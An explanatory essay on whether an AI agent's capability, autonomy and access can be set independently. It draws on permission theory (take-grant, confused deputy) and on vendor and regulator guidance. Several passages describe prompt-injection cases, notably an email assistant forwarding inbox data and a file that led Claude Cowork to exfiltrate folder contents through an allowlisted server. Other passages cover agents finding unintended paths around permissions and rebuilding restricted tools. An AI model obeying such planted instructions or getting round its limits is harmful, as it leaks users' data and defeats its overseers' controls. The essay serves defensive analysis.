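# Can an AI agent's capability, autonomy and access be adjusted independently?

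## What are the three controls, and who says they can be set separately?

An AI agent is a software system in which a model, usually a large language model, pursues a goal over many steps using tools such as a web browser, a command line, a company database or an email account. An agent that goes wrong can delete a file or pay the wrong person, so the people who build, buy and regulate agents want ways to limit what agents do.

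Most published guidance uses three controls. Capability is what an agent can do when it tries, given the tools it has. Autonomy is how far the agent acts without a person deciding or approving its steps. Access is the data, tools, networks and accounts that someone has given it. The usual assumption is that a deployer can adjust each one without changing the others, for instance by running a very capable model in a tightly restricted environment. If that assumption is wrong, a company can't simply keep its existing limits when it adopts a new model, and has to check each time whether they still work.

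### One coding agent, three controls

A coding agent, for example, might read a repository (a software project's files), run programs and install packages (code that others publish for reuse). Its capability determines whether it can find the cause of a failing test or only fix typos. Its autonomy depends on whether a programmer approves every command, approves only the risky ones, or reviews only the result. Its access covers the repository, the machine that runs its programs, the servers that supply packages, and any accounts the programmer has connected.

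The phrase "given the tools it has" already ties capability to access. Even an excellent model cannot run a test without a command line, and a newly installed package may let the agent do something it could not do before. It therefore helps to distinguish the underlying model's skill, which a deployer changes by picking another model, from the tools, which a deployer grants or withholds. Terminology varies in the literature, where several authors use "agency" or "action-space" for something close to access, and some count tools as part of capability.

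One way to limit an agent's access is a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to restrict what a program inside it can reach. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the user's operating system enforces the sandbox for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. By default, Codex can write only in the active workspace (roughly, the current project folder) and has no network connection.

An allowlist is a list of the destinations or actions a system permits, with all others blocked. A programmer who wants Codex to reach only one package server can switch on its network filter and put only that server's address on the allowlist. A credential is a password, key or token that proves a right to use a system. The cloud version of Codex has a setup phase, which can use the network to install the packages a project needs. Stored credentials are available only in that phase. The system removes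 them before the agent starts work, so the agent can use the installed packages without having access to the credentials. The agent works offline by default.

Least privilege is the rule that a program gets only the rights its task needs. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in the security community's list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models, gives the example of an agent that recommends products to shoppers. The agent might need to read the product table, but it doesn't need to read other tables or to add, change or delete records.

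### The case for separate controls

The plainest argument for separation is that products already have separate settings. UT Austin lecture slides on agent permissions reduce every permission system to two questions: what can the agent touch, and when must it ask? Codex has a setting for each. The sandbox mode limits what the agent's commands can do, and the approval policy determines when the agent must stop for a decision. OpenAI states that programmers can turn off approval prompts in every sandbox mode. The same model can therefore read files without changing anything or asking for approval, edit freely in one folder and ask before working outside it, or run with no sandbox and no approvals, which OpenAI labels "not recommended". OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes the company using the same two settings in its own deployment of Codex.

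Another reason for security practitioners to like separate controls is that they don't require anyone to predict what the model will do. OWASP's entry lists three root causes of damage by agents: too much functionality, too many permissions and too much autonomy. (Functionality and permissions both fall under access as defined above.) Its main example is an assistant that summarises a user's email through a plugin that can also send mail. An attacker sends a message containing a prompt injection, which is text planted for an AI system to read and follow as an instruction. The assistant then searches the inbox for sensitive information and forwards it to the attacker.

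OWASP gives a remedy for each cause. The developer can choose a plugin that only reads mail, connect it with a credential that only allows reading, or require the user to press "send" on every draft. Any one of these would have stopped this attack without a smarter model or one that is harder to trick. That is a strength, because nobody can yet guarantee that such a message will never trick a model.

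Excessive agency rose from sixth on OWASP's 2025 list to third on its 2026 list, and SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* describes the new entry in terms of the same three excesses. In OWASP's announcement (2026), Steve Wilson, who founded the list, urges developers to assume that AI will sometimes fail or be fooled and to put enforceable controls around what it can "access, decide and do".

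Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, make the conceptual argument that autonomy is a design decision, separate from what the agent can do and from the environment it works in. They reject the view that it is "an inevitable consequence of increasing agent capability". They define five levels of autonomy by the role left to the user, and describe one imaginary agent at each level. The model, the tools (screen navigation, web browsing, code execution, document writing), the computer and the request stay the same throughout. The request is for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

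As an operator, the user plans the research and does the searching, while the agent suggests queries and summarises a page when asked. As a collaborator, the user shares a plan with the agent. The agent reads reports while the user analyses the data, and the user can take over the agent's part at any moment. As a consultant, the user no longer has direct control. The agent plans and executes, and the user gives feedback, answers questions or pauses it. As an approver, the user hears from the agent only when it meets a problem it cannot resolve alone, such as a login page, or when an action needs sign-off. As an observer, the user receives a finished report and, while the agent works, can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch.

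Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from what they call agency, which in practice depends on the agent's tools. An agent that can use only a calculator but runs unsupervised in the background all day has low agency and high autonomy. An agent that has many tools but keeps asking its user for feedback has high agency and low autonomy. If both kinds of agent can exist, neither property determines the other.

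ExxonMobil has put a version of this into practice. In *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), Zheng, Dong and colleagues at the company rate each AI system twice, once for capability (C1 to C5) and once for the autonomy the company allows it (A1 to A5). They base this on ordinary workplaces, where an employee may be able to do a job alone and still have to ask first.

One of Zheng and colleagues' deployed systems finds and repairs gaps in drilling-sensor data. They rate it C4, meaning it can pursue an open-ended goal over several steps, but the company runs it at A3, under human supervision, because an unsupervised repair job can corrupt the data systems downstream. Another system answers engineers' questions about oil-field operations, where staff review about 20,000 field reports a year. It could work at A3, but the company holds it at A2, where it only advises, because nobody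 can undo a wrong equipment size once the equipment is down the well. The company could also move the data-repair system between A2 and A3 as its confidence in the system changes, without rating the system's capability again. These two deployments in one firm show that an organisation can set autonomy below what a system could manage, but they don't test whether that setting holds under strain.

Regulators draw the same picture. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, separates an agent's action-space (its tools and the permissions on them) from its autonomy, and fills in all four corners for a software engineering agent:

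| | Smaller action-space | Larger action-space |
|---|---|---|
| Less autonomy | Lists the files in a directory; needs approval to read one; cannot write or use the web | Browses the web and changes files, with approval at each step or a fixed procedure |
| More autonomy | Searches and reads any file on its own; cannot write or reach outside systems | Browses, writes code, runs tests and releases features on its own |

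*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) treats autonomy and agency as orthogonal axes, meaning that either can vary without the other. Its definition of agency covers both tools and data, so it is close to access. One of its examples is a "supertool", which has high agency and low autonomy. It can make powerful and even irreversible changes, but only when a person triggers each step. Another is an "autonomous monitor", which has high autonomy and low agency. It scans new legislation unattended but cannot alter any official record. The paper adds that reversibility depends on the action itself, so requiring a person's approval, which is part of the autonomy design, does not make an action reversible.

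### The dependence these authors already admit

None of these authors thinks the controls are unrelated. In Zheng and colleagues' scheme, capability limits how much autonomy a company may allow.

| Capability | What the system can manage | Highest autonomy allowed | The person's part at that level |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Returns a result when called | A1 | Carries out the task, calling the agent as needed |
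| C2 | Reasons well enough to help people decide | A2 | Gives instructions and does all the acting |
| C3 | Plans and uses tools to finish a defined task | A3 | Supervises |
| C4 | Plans and finishes open-ended work from a goal | A4 | Sets goals and constraints |
| C5 | Runs a whole operation and adapts | A5 | Sets policy |

Two five-point scales could form twenty-five pairs, but the ceiling on autonomy allows only fifteen. The company can choose freely within that limit, but a better model raises the ceiling and allows an autonomy setting that the scheme had ruled out.

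The ceiling may not belong there for every task. Feng and colleagues' calculator agent looks like a low-capability system, but they are willing to let it run unattended because a less capable agent can handle a simple, well-scoped job alone. Zheng and colleagues would seem to cap its autonomy near the bottom. The ceiling makes most sense for open-ended work, where an agent that cannot plan will fail without help.

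Capability in this scheme also depends on tools, since "tool calling" is part of what makes a system C3. In the data-repair system, each component rates C3 alone, but together they rate C4 because they can find a gap, diagnose it and start the repair. A company can therefore raise capability by connecting agents, without changing their models.

Feng and colleagues also concede a limit to this independence in their proposal for autonomy certificates. An outside body would certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent operates with a stated model, set of prompts and tools, and environment. If the developer changes any of these, the certificate can lapse and the developer has to apply again. For example, adding a tool that can manipulate a database expands the situations in which the agent may need to ask for input. Developers can therefore choose the level of autonomy freely when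 they design an agent, but evidence about one configuration does not carry over to the next.

Safin and Balta draw autonomy and agency as perpendicular axes but also call them coupled. The more autonomy an agent has, the fewer chances a person gets to correct its errors, so it needs narrower agency to work reliably. Safin and Balta sketch curves joining equally workable combinations, but warn that the curves are qualitative and don't represent a measured relationship. Model capability shifts the curves, so a task that needs sign-off under a weaker model may run unattended under a stronger one. The dimensions can be both "orthogonal" and "coupled" because a designer can choose any combination of the two, but only some combinations are worth deploying.

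Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, surveyed how researchers evaluate agents and found that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, which test whether the agent completes tasks. One scale they review, by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, runs from a system that can do a single automated task to one that can do all tasks without oversight, so an agent moves up the scale by becoming more capable. Another, from the OECD, ranks systems by the role a person plays in decisions, from acting on the system's advice, to approving its action, to being able to step in and stop it, to playing no part. Only a scale like the OECD's can show autonomy staying the same while capability rises, because a task-completion scale rates a more capable agent as more autonomous however much autonomy the developer has given it.

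Feng and colleagues noticed the problem and proposed measuring how much help an agent needs. An evaluator first runs the agent alone, and rates it at the observer level if it passes a set accuracy threshold. If it fails, the evaluator adds approvals, then consultation and so on, until it passes. This is better than a bare benchmark, but the rating still depends on capability because the agent has to meet the threshold. If a programmer swaps a stronger model into the coding agent, the agent needs less help to pass, so its autonomy rating can go up even though every approval rule is the same.

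Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, rates agents on five dimensions and holds that evaluators can assess each one independently, although the dimensions affect one another. Bent says the autonomy a system can achieve is closely tied to how well it understands and manipulates its environment. This is partly a matter of definition, because Bent counts recovery from errors, which is a skill, as autonomy. Bent also rates a robot vacuum cleaner at the lowest level for dealing with its environment and at the middle level for autonomy, so the tie is fairly loose, though the ratings are illustrative judgements.

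### Three meanings of "independent"

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from one word doing three jobs.

Independence of setting means that a deployer can change one control without changing the others. Independence of enforcement means that each setting holds however the others are set. For example, a sandbox that confines a weak model would also confine a strong one, and an agent that must ask for approval would still ask when given wider access. Independence of risk means that turning up one control adds the same danger however the others are set.

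The controls can be set independently even when the other two kinds of independence fail. A programmer can replace a coding agent's model without changing the sandbox configuration. But if the new model finds a gap that the old one would have missed, the same configuration no longer contains the agent. Even if the sandbox still works, giving the agent network access adds less risk when a human checks every command than when the agent works alone all night.

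Nearly all the evidence for separation supports the claim that the controls can be set independently, and it is convincing on that point. With Codex's switches, in Feng and colleagues' five runs of one agent, and in ExxonMobil's two deployments, people set one control while holding others fixed.

Claims about enforcement are rarer and need different evidence. The UT Austin slides describe a boundary that holds "even when the agent is wrong about what it is doing", because the operating system enforces it. Safin and Balta say much the same of limits built into a tool, which rejects a forbidden request no matter what led the model to make it. These are good reasons to prefer such limits to a line in the agent's instructions. IMDA likewise warns that an agent may bypass or "forget" an approval rule that exists only in its prompt. But the software that enforces a limit can also have flaws. OpenAI's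 documentation says one of its network checks reduces a known risk but does not eliminate it. A limit on what an agent is allowed to do directly also may not limit what it can cause through other programs and people.

At Feng and colleagues' approver level, the agent has to recognise which actions are consequential enough to need approval, which they list as an open problem. Where the agent makes that judgement, how well the autonomy setting works depends on the agent's capability.

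Independence of risk is the easiest of the three to reject. IMDA treats risk as a function of likelihood and impact. It places autonomy under likelihood and most questions of access under impact, such as whether the agent can see sensitive data or write as well as read. Lassiter and Bent's survey includes a safety metric that defines risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by its expected severity, so the effect of either factor on risk depends on the other.

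In an invented example, the coding agent makes a harmful error in one task in 1,000 when a programmer approves each command, and in one task in 100 when nobody does. An error causes 10 units of damage if the agent can write only to a test copy, and 1,000 if it can write to the live system. Moving the agent from the test copy to the live system then adds 0.99 units of expected damage per task with approval and ten times as much, 9.9 units, at the higher autonomy setting without it.

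The factors do not divide neatly. IMDA lists access to external systems under both headings, since an agent with such access can leak data and also meets more prompt injections. The model's skill appears under neither, though IMDA says its lists are not exhaustive. Feng and colleagues give a case where skill matters a great deal. One agent can earn money by itself, and another can do so once a user clicks "approve". A safety framework that tests only for unaided success would rate the second as safer. But if the click is easy to get, the two carry similar risks, so changing the user's role from observer to approver does little to reduce risk when the agent can do everything else.

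Deployers who think about risk this way set the controls together. Dayos, an automation company that IMDA uses as a case study, scored each type of internal IT request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, such as diagnosing failed connections between systems, it proposes a fix for an engineer to approve. It does not handle production deployments or security changes.

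## Does a permission limit what an agent can bring about?

The access settings in a product such as Codex are permissions, which determine what actions an agent may take directly. But an agent also has effects through whatever acts on its output, such as a server that runs its code or a colleague who carries out a request in its email. Security researchers call everything a program can bring about, directly or through others, its authority. Deployers set permissions to limit an agent's authority, but that authority can be much broader than the permissions themselves.

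### Why authority is harder to look up

*Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) illustrates the difference between permission and authority with two programs, Alice and Bob, and a password file. Alice has permission to read the file and Bob does not, but Alice may send Bob messages. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, Bob has authority to read the file, even though neither program has broken a rule and Bob's row in the permissions table has not changed.

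Anyone with the table can look up Bob's permissions, but his authority also depends on how Alice and every other program on a permitted route between him and the file behave. Miller and Shapiro describe a cautious method, which is to assume that every program passes on whatever it can and then trace the routes. If there is no route, Bob cannot get the text, but finding one shows only that he might. Someone who knows how the programs behave can give a more precise answer. For example, if Alice is a ten-line script that only ever reports the file's size, Bob won't learn any passwords from it.

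Nobody can work out a language model's behaviour from its code in that way. A deployer who wants a dependable limit on an agent therefore has to use the cautious method, which will often give the answer "maybe" for an agent with email, a browser and a command line.

Behaviour can also make authority smaller than it looks, or hide it. Suppose Alice wants to let Bob use a database for a week. Using a design that dates from 1974, she can give him access to a small go-between program that forwards his requests to the database until she switches it off. The permissions table now shows that Bob may use the go-between, but not that he can reach the database through it. If the database later turns out to be compromised and an investigator asks for a list of everyone with permission to use it, Bob won't be on the list. Miller and Shapiro point out that the list is misleading even though Alice followed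 good security practice and nobody did anything wrong.

The way a user makes a request can also change how much authority a program needs. On a Unix system, the standard copy command receives two file names. It has to be able to open whatever files the user might name, so it needs access to all of the user's files. With a slightly different command, the user's shell (the program that reads typed commands) opens the two files itself and passes only those to the copying program. The copy is the same, but the program that makes it needs access to only two files. A coding agent that runs under a programmer's account, like the standard copy command, has access to all of the programmer's files unless a sandbox restricts it. "Least privilege" could therefore mean least permission or least authority, and Miller and Shapiro call the difference enormous.

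Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) describes the form of this problem that matters most for private data. A customer gives data to a service, which is a program someone else wrote. If the service gives wrong results, the customer has those results as evidence, but if it leaks the data to the service's owner, there is generally no sign of the leak. Lampson called preventing such leaks the confinement problem. Under his rule of transitivity, if a confined program calls another program, the customer must either trust that program or confine it too. An agent's sandbox doesn't satisfy this rule if the agent can send data to an outside tool that nobody has confined.

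Miller and Shapiro compare a confined program to a pocket calculator from a manufacturer the buyer doesn't trust. The buyer can safely type in financial data because the calculator visibly has no wires coming out of it. If the manufacturer offered the same calculator as a website, the buyer couldn't check where the data went. An agent whose model runs on its developer's servers is like the website, because its user can't check this either. Their analysis covers only open communication and excludes covert channels, where a program signals through something like the timing of its actions.

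### Can anyone check in advance whether a right will spread?

Permissions change as people share files and connect accounts. A permission table that looks fine today might, after a dozen legitimate steps, allow something nobody intended. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) asked in *Protection in Operating Systems* whether an algorithm could detect this beforehand.

Their model starts from an access matrix. It has a row for every subject (such as a running program) and a column for every object (such as a file, or another subject). Each cell lists the rights that the subject holds over the object. In one of their examples, Sam has created two files and shared them with Joe:

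| | Sam | Joe | Code | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam | none | none | own | own |
| Joe | none | none | execute | read |

A fixed set of commands can change the matrix. A command may first test whether certain rights are present, then carries out a short list of operations. The six possible operations are to enter a right, delete a right, create a subject, destroy a subject, create an object, and destroy an object. For example, the command that shared Data tests that Sam owns the file and then enters "read" in Joe's cell.

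A command leaks a right if it enters that right in a matrix cell that didn't contain it. A starting matrix is unsafe for a right if some sequence of commands can leak it. Most systems are meant for sharing, so nearly every useful system leaks in this sense. To make the test meaningful, Harrison and colleagues suggest removing from the matrix the subjects whom the owner trusts not to pass the right on, before checking whether the right can still spread.

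They proved that no algorithm can answer this question for every system. The proof uses a Turing machine, the simple abstract computer with which mathematicians define computation. It has a tape divided into cells, each holding a symbol, and a head that sits on one cell at a time and is always in one of a finite number of states. Harrison and colleagues show how to build a protection system that imitates any such machine:

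- Each tape cell becomes a subject, and each subject owns the next one, which keeps them in order.
- A right that a subject holds over itself records the symbol in its cell. One subject also holds a right that marks the head's position and state.
- Each possible move of the machine becomes a command, which tests for the rights that describe the current situation and replaces them with the rights that describe the next. If the machine needs more tape, the command creates a new subject.

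The right that stands for the machine's final state leaks exactly when the machine reaches that state. No algorithm can tell, for every machine, whether it will reach its final state, so none can decide safety for every protection system. This is true even for at least one fixed set of commands, where no algorithm can decide safety for every starting matrix.

The commands in this proof are very weak, with no loops and no way to test whether a right is absent. The difficulty comes entirely from chaining them together. According to Purdue University's lecture slides *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*, the question stays undecidable in the monotonic case, where commands only add to the matrix.

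Some restrictions do make it answerable:

| Restriction on the commands | Can an algorithm always decide? | How hard is it? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | |
| Commands only add, never delete or destroy | No | |
| Each command performs just one operation | Yes | Manageable for any one fixed set of commands; NP-complete (no known method is fast on every large case) if the commands can vary |
| No command creates anything | Yes | Probably takes exponential time |
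| Take-grant rules (explained below) | Yes | Takes time proportional to the size of the system |

Harrison and colleagues thought the one-operation case was too restricted to describe interesting systems, because even creating a file and recording its owner takes two operations. In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li later found that the original proof about that case wrongly treated such systems as monotonic, and they corrected the proof.

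Miller and Shapiro complain that people often misread the 1976 theorem as showing that nobody can ever check a permission system. The theorem shows only that no single method can check every system. Someone may still be able to prove a particular system safe, much as people can prove that a particular programming language's grammar is unambiguous although no algorithm can test every grammar. Real computers are finite, which makes the question decidable in principle, but the case without creation shows that the answer can still take far too long to compute.

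### A case that takes one pass

Jones, Lipton and Snyder (1976), in *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security*, responded by studying one specific set of rules. They observed that the basic operations of protection systems look simple but can interact in extremely complex ways, so informal arguments for security tend to miss something. Their take-grant model draws the system as a graph, with an arrow from one node to another for each set of rights. Some nodes are subjects, which can act, and others are passive objects such as files. There are four rules:

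- **Take:** a subject with the "take" right over a node can copy any right that node holds.
- **Grant:** a subject with the "grant" right over a node can give it any right the subject holds.
- **Create:** a subject can make a new node and hold any rights over it.
- **Remove:** a subject can give up its own rights over a node.

Suppose nodes A and B are subjects and node C is a file. B can read C, but A has no rights to C. If A has the take right over B, A can take the right to read C from B without B doing anything.

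Now give A the grant right over B instead. A can only hand rights to B, so it looks as though nothing can come back. But it can if B cooperates, as Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, illustrates with a four-step sequence:

1. A creates a new node, D, and holds take and grant rights over it.
2. A grants B the right to grant things to D.
3. B grants D the right to read C.
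4. A takes the right to read C from D.

Every step is legal, and D works like a drop box. Bishop (1988), in *The Sharing of Rights and Information in a Capability-Based Protection System*, draws the general conclusion: between two subjects that cooperate, it doesn't matter which way the arrow points or whether its label is take or grant. (In Bishop's title, "capability" means a token that grants access to something, not an agent's skill.)

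In a graph made only of subjects, A can get a right if somebody holds it and an unbroken chain of take or grant arrows, pointing in any direction, connects A to the holder. A computer can test this quickly by tracing the connections in one pass. Passive nodes, such as files, complicate the test because they cannot take or grant rights themselves, so the arrows around them have to point the right way. The time still grows only in proportion to the size of the graph, even though A could create an unlimited number of new nodes.

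Snyder also asked whether A could get the right to read C without its holder granting it, which he called theft. A can steal the right if there is a take arrow from A to B, but not if there is only a grant arrow, because B then has to give the right away. He then showed how to calculate the smallest number of subjects that have to act, which is one in the take version and two in the grant version. A deployer could use that number, since a route that needs four separate programs to cooperate is less worrying than one an agent can use alone, though perhaps not by much if all four run on the same model.

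These results concern rights, but information can spread even when rights do not. Bishop describes a user who sees a document he has no right to read. If B copies the contents of document C into a folder that A can read, A has the information but still has no right to C. Bishop traces such flows with a separate set of rules, so a deployer worried about leaks has to run that analysis as well.

### Twenty tools

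An agent with 20 tools can use them in 400 ordered pairs, including pairs that repeat a tool, and in 3.2 million sequences of five. A reviewer who spent a minute on each could check all the pairs in a working day, but would need more than six years of nonstop work to check the sequences of five. Reviewing tools singly or in pairs therefore leaves most combinations unexamined. It would catch the danger in OWASP's email assistant, where the harm requires only reading and then sending, but it could miss a harm that depends on a third tool used in between.

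Review can still be possible when there are too many sequences to check one by one. The take-grant test covers infinitely many sequences in one pass because four rules describe everything that can happen. The effects of a command line or a web browser can't be described so briefly, because they depend on what else is on the machine or the internet. *Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006) starts from the same problem in ordinary software, where people combine separately written programs so that they can work together, and the programs interfere destructively in ways nobody anticipated.

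A related benchmark, *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), splits tasks rather than combining tools. It compares how seven models respond to a harmful task given whole and to the same task given as a series of harmless-looking parts, with the conversation history cleared between parts.

A simple model shows how an agent's skill and its freedom from review can multiply each other's effects. Suppose an agent works on a task without review, and each attempt has a probability *p* of finding an unintended path to a result its permissions were supposed to prevent. The agent may find such a path without meaning to, while trying to get past an error. The chance that at least one of *m* attempts finds a path is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*m*. The values of *p* below are invented.

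| Attempts without review (*m*) | Weaker agent, *p* = 0.001 | Stronger agent, *p* = 0.01 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.9 points |
| 10 | 1.0% | 9.6% | 8.6 points |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63.4% | 53.9 points |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | almost 100% | 36.8 points |

Replacing the weaker model with the stronger one adds less than one percentage point of risk if a person reviews the agent's work after every attempt, but about 54 points if the agent makes 100 attempts before anyone reviews them. The gap narrows again at 1,000 attempts because the weaker agent has probably found a path too. A company that tests each new model with a single attempt would see almost no difference between the two models.

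The formula unrealistically assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. An agent that learns from error messages is more likely to succeed on later attempts, so the true risk is higher than the formula gives. The risk can also be lower, if attempts tend to fail together. Suppose that half of all deployments contain no unintended path, and that in the other half each attempt finds one with probability 0.02. The average probability is still 0.01, but the chance of success over 100 attempts falls from 63% to 43%, because repeated attempts can't succeed in the deployments with no path. The model is useful for showing that the two controls interact, but not for predicting the size of the effect in a real system.

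### Making what one was refused

An agent that cannot reach a forbidden tool may be able to build its own version. This matters most for managed access, where a developer restricts a potentially dangerous tool to approved users. In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) proposes tiers of access based on a tool's risk, with criteria for who counts as a legitimate user and practices for verifying users. NTI also values managed access because it gives developers a basis for overseeing how people use a tool. Someone who uses a rebuilt copy avoids both the restriction and the oversight.

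*ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), a study published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), tested whether coding agents could re-create biological AI tools from limited descriptions of published research. The agents worked in a sandbox without internet access and had training data and a fixed amount of time and computing power. They showed substantial ability to reproduce some of the tools but limited ability to reproduce a highly complex one. The study found moderate evidence that some agents remembered material from their training. If they did, the results are a less reliable guide to whether agents could re-create unreleased tools.

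*ReproBAIT* concludes that withholding a tool's code does not by itself ensure control over access to what the tool can do. It suggests more work on controlling data, since an agent without the training data or the computing power could not have rebuilt the tool in the same way. Access controls can still work against a capable agent, but they may have to cover data and computing power as well as the finished tool. In *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026), AISI expects agents to get better at rebuilding these tools, so a restriction that works with this year's models may need to cover more things next year.

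In Miller and Shapiro's model, a program can gain access to an existing object only through a chain of earlier access, but that rule doesn't protect plain data. A program that can work out someone's private key, for example, doesn't need to be given it. A trained AI tool is largely a file of numbers, so skill can substitute for permission there too. But an agent that builds a perfect imitation of a company's bank account or live customer database still has no access to the original.

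### What a provable limit requires

Engineers can respond to the undecidability result by choosing to build systems whose safety they can check. Harrison and colleagues drew that lesson themselves, and Miller and Shapiro cite three protection systems for which researchers have shown that safety is decidable. The theoretical models also apply to real systems. *Practical Take-Grant Systems*, a doctoral thesis, used an extended version of take-grant to look for weaknesses in an existing computer system and work out fixes.

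To use this approach for an agent, a deployer has to ensure that permissions can change only by the rules the analysis assumes. If the agent can install a package or connect a new service, the rules have to include those actions, or someone has to repeat the analysis after each one. A linear-time test makes the analysis quick to repeat, but someone still has to keep the graph accurate.

The graph also has to include every person and thing on a route to something valuable. An administrator who reads the agent's emails and can open any file is a subject with many rights. The cautious method assumes that the administrator will pass all of them on, so including even one such person changes most of the answers to "maybe".

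To rule out an effect that an agent might otherwise bring about, the deployer needs to put something predictable on the route to it. Miller and Shapiro's example is a very short program that lets one party send whole numbers to another and lets nothing travel back. The limit holds however complicated or untrustworthy the programs at either end are, because it depends only on the short program between them. Miller and Shapiro advise using the cautious method for potential adversaries and relying on a program's behaviour only where one has reason to think one understands it. For an agent, that means treating the model as the adversary and keeping the trusted parts small, which is the approach of object-capability designs.

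Someone also has to know what the task requires. *The Structure of Authority* (Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro, 2004) argues that treating security as a separate concern has failed because the people who handle it don't know the least authority a job needs. This is harder to know for general-purpose agents. A company can list what a drilling-data repair system needs, but a programmer who asks an agent to "fix the build" may not know what the agent will need until it has finished.

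Where a deployer can meet these conditions, access can be enforced independently of capability and autonomy. If no permitted route leads to the payroll records, a smarter agent won't find one, and neither will an agent that tries 1,000 times. In the model above, *p* is then zero for every route that the analysis covers, and the remaining risk is that the software enforcing the rules has a flaw.

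## Can an agent's limits be bypassed through another program's rights?

An agent that can't reach the payroll records can't leak them, but most useful agents need to read private files, call outside services or change code that other people rely on. Someone who lacks those rights may try to make the agent use them, and the agent may get results through a program with more rights than its own. Security researchers call a program a confused deputy if it uses its own rights on behalf of a person or program that lacks them.

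### The compiler that destroyed the bills

The name comes from a 1988 article by Norm Hardy, *The Confused Deputy*. Hardy describes an event that happened about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. He calls the story "nearly true" because he changed some inessential details.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can execute. They could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output. To learn which features of the programming language people used, Tymshare's engineers made the compiler record statistics in a file in its own directory. They gave it permission to write anywhere in that directory, which also held Tymshare's billing records.

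One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. When the compiler tried to open the file for writing, the operating system allowed it because the compiler had a licence for the directory. The compiler then wrote its debugging output over the billing records, and Tymshare lost them.

Hardy had trouble saying what the compiler should have done differently. It could have refused to write debugging output in that directory, but some people had a legitimate reason to want it there. It could have refused to touch the billing file, but the directory held other sensitive files, and someone would have had to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until the engineers granted the licence for the statistics file, which made it wrong even though nobody had changed it. A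 company can likewise make a safe workflow unsafe by connecting an existing agent to one more account.

Hardy traced the problem to the compiler's two sources of rights, the customer running it and its own licence. It was supposed to use the customer's rights for debugging output and its licence for statistics, but it could not tell the operating system which to apply to a request. The customer therefore had authority over the billing file through the compiler, despite having no permission to write to it.

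Tymshare first added a command that let a program choose between its two sets of rights, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred to have the customer give the compiler a token that both identifies the output file and grants the right to write to it. (Miller and Shapiro's safer copy command works the same way.) A customer who has no right to the billing file has no token to hand over, so the compiler doesn't have to check anything.

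### Why language models are easier to confuse

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives a direct modern equivalent. An employee asks a company's agent for everyone's salary. The employee has no right to open the personnel database, but the agent does because it also performs administrative tasks. If the agent answers, it has used its own rights where it should have used the employee's.

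Under the paper's formal test, an agent is a confused deputy if it has a right to a resource that the user lacks. On its own, this test would wrongly count the compiler's writing to its statistics file as a failure, even though the compiler had its licence so that it could write there. The test also misses OWASP's email assistant, which forwards the user's mail to an attacker, because the user has the right to read that mail. To classify both cases correctly, a system would need to identify whom the agent is acting for at each step.

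That is hard to establish for a language model, because its instructions and its data arrive in the same text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains the difficulty by comparing it with an older attack on databases. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a field meant for something like a name, and a badly written website executes it. Developers can prevent this by having the website send its own commands separately from what the user typed, so that the database never treats the user's text as a command.

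A language model has no such separation between instructions and data. It receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of a web page as one sequence, and predicts what text comes next. Developers can mark the web page as data and train the model to give it less weight, but the model still has to interpret the marking. David C therefore calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and doubts that anyone will ever eliminate prompt injection the way developers can SQL injection.

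Hardy's remedy is also less useful for an AI agent than for his compiler. The compiler's code always distinguished debugging output from statistics, and lacked only a way to express the distinction. *Silent Egress* (2026) points out that an agent may instead be unsure what its user wanted. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a web page, and the page contains a request to send some data elsewhere. Even with separate tokens for reading and sending, the agent could use the wrong one if it mistakes the page's request for part of the user's.

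Agents also cannot avoid text from strangers. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that their normal work includes reading web pages, emails and database records. Any of these can contain a planted instruction.

### When an outsider uses the agent

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, from May 2026, is the most detailed public account of such failures in a developer's own products. One case involves Claude Cowork, an agent for general office work that runs code in a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system) on the user's desktop. The user chooses a folder for the agent to work in, and an allowlist restricts which servers it can contact. Anthropic's servers are on the list because the product can't function without them.

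An outside party reported that a malicious file in the user's folder could exploit this arrangement. Following instructions hidden in the file, Claude read other files in the folder and uploaded them to the attacker's Anthropic account. The network filter allowed the upload because it was going to an approved address. Anthropic said the sandbox had "worked perfectly" even though the data was exfiltrated.

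Anthropic concluded that each entry on the allowlist grants the agent every function available at that address, although it had previously thought of the list as only the places the agent could contact. In this case, those functions included uploading files to any customer's account. A programmer who adds even one package server to a coding agent's allowlist needs to know what other requests that server accepts.

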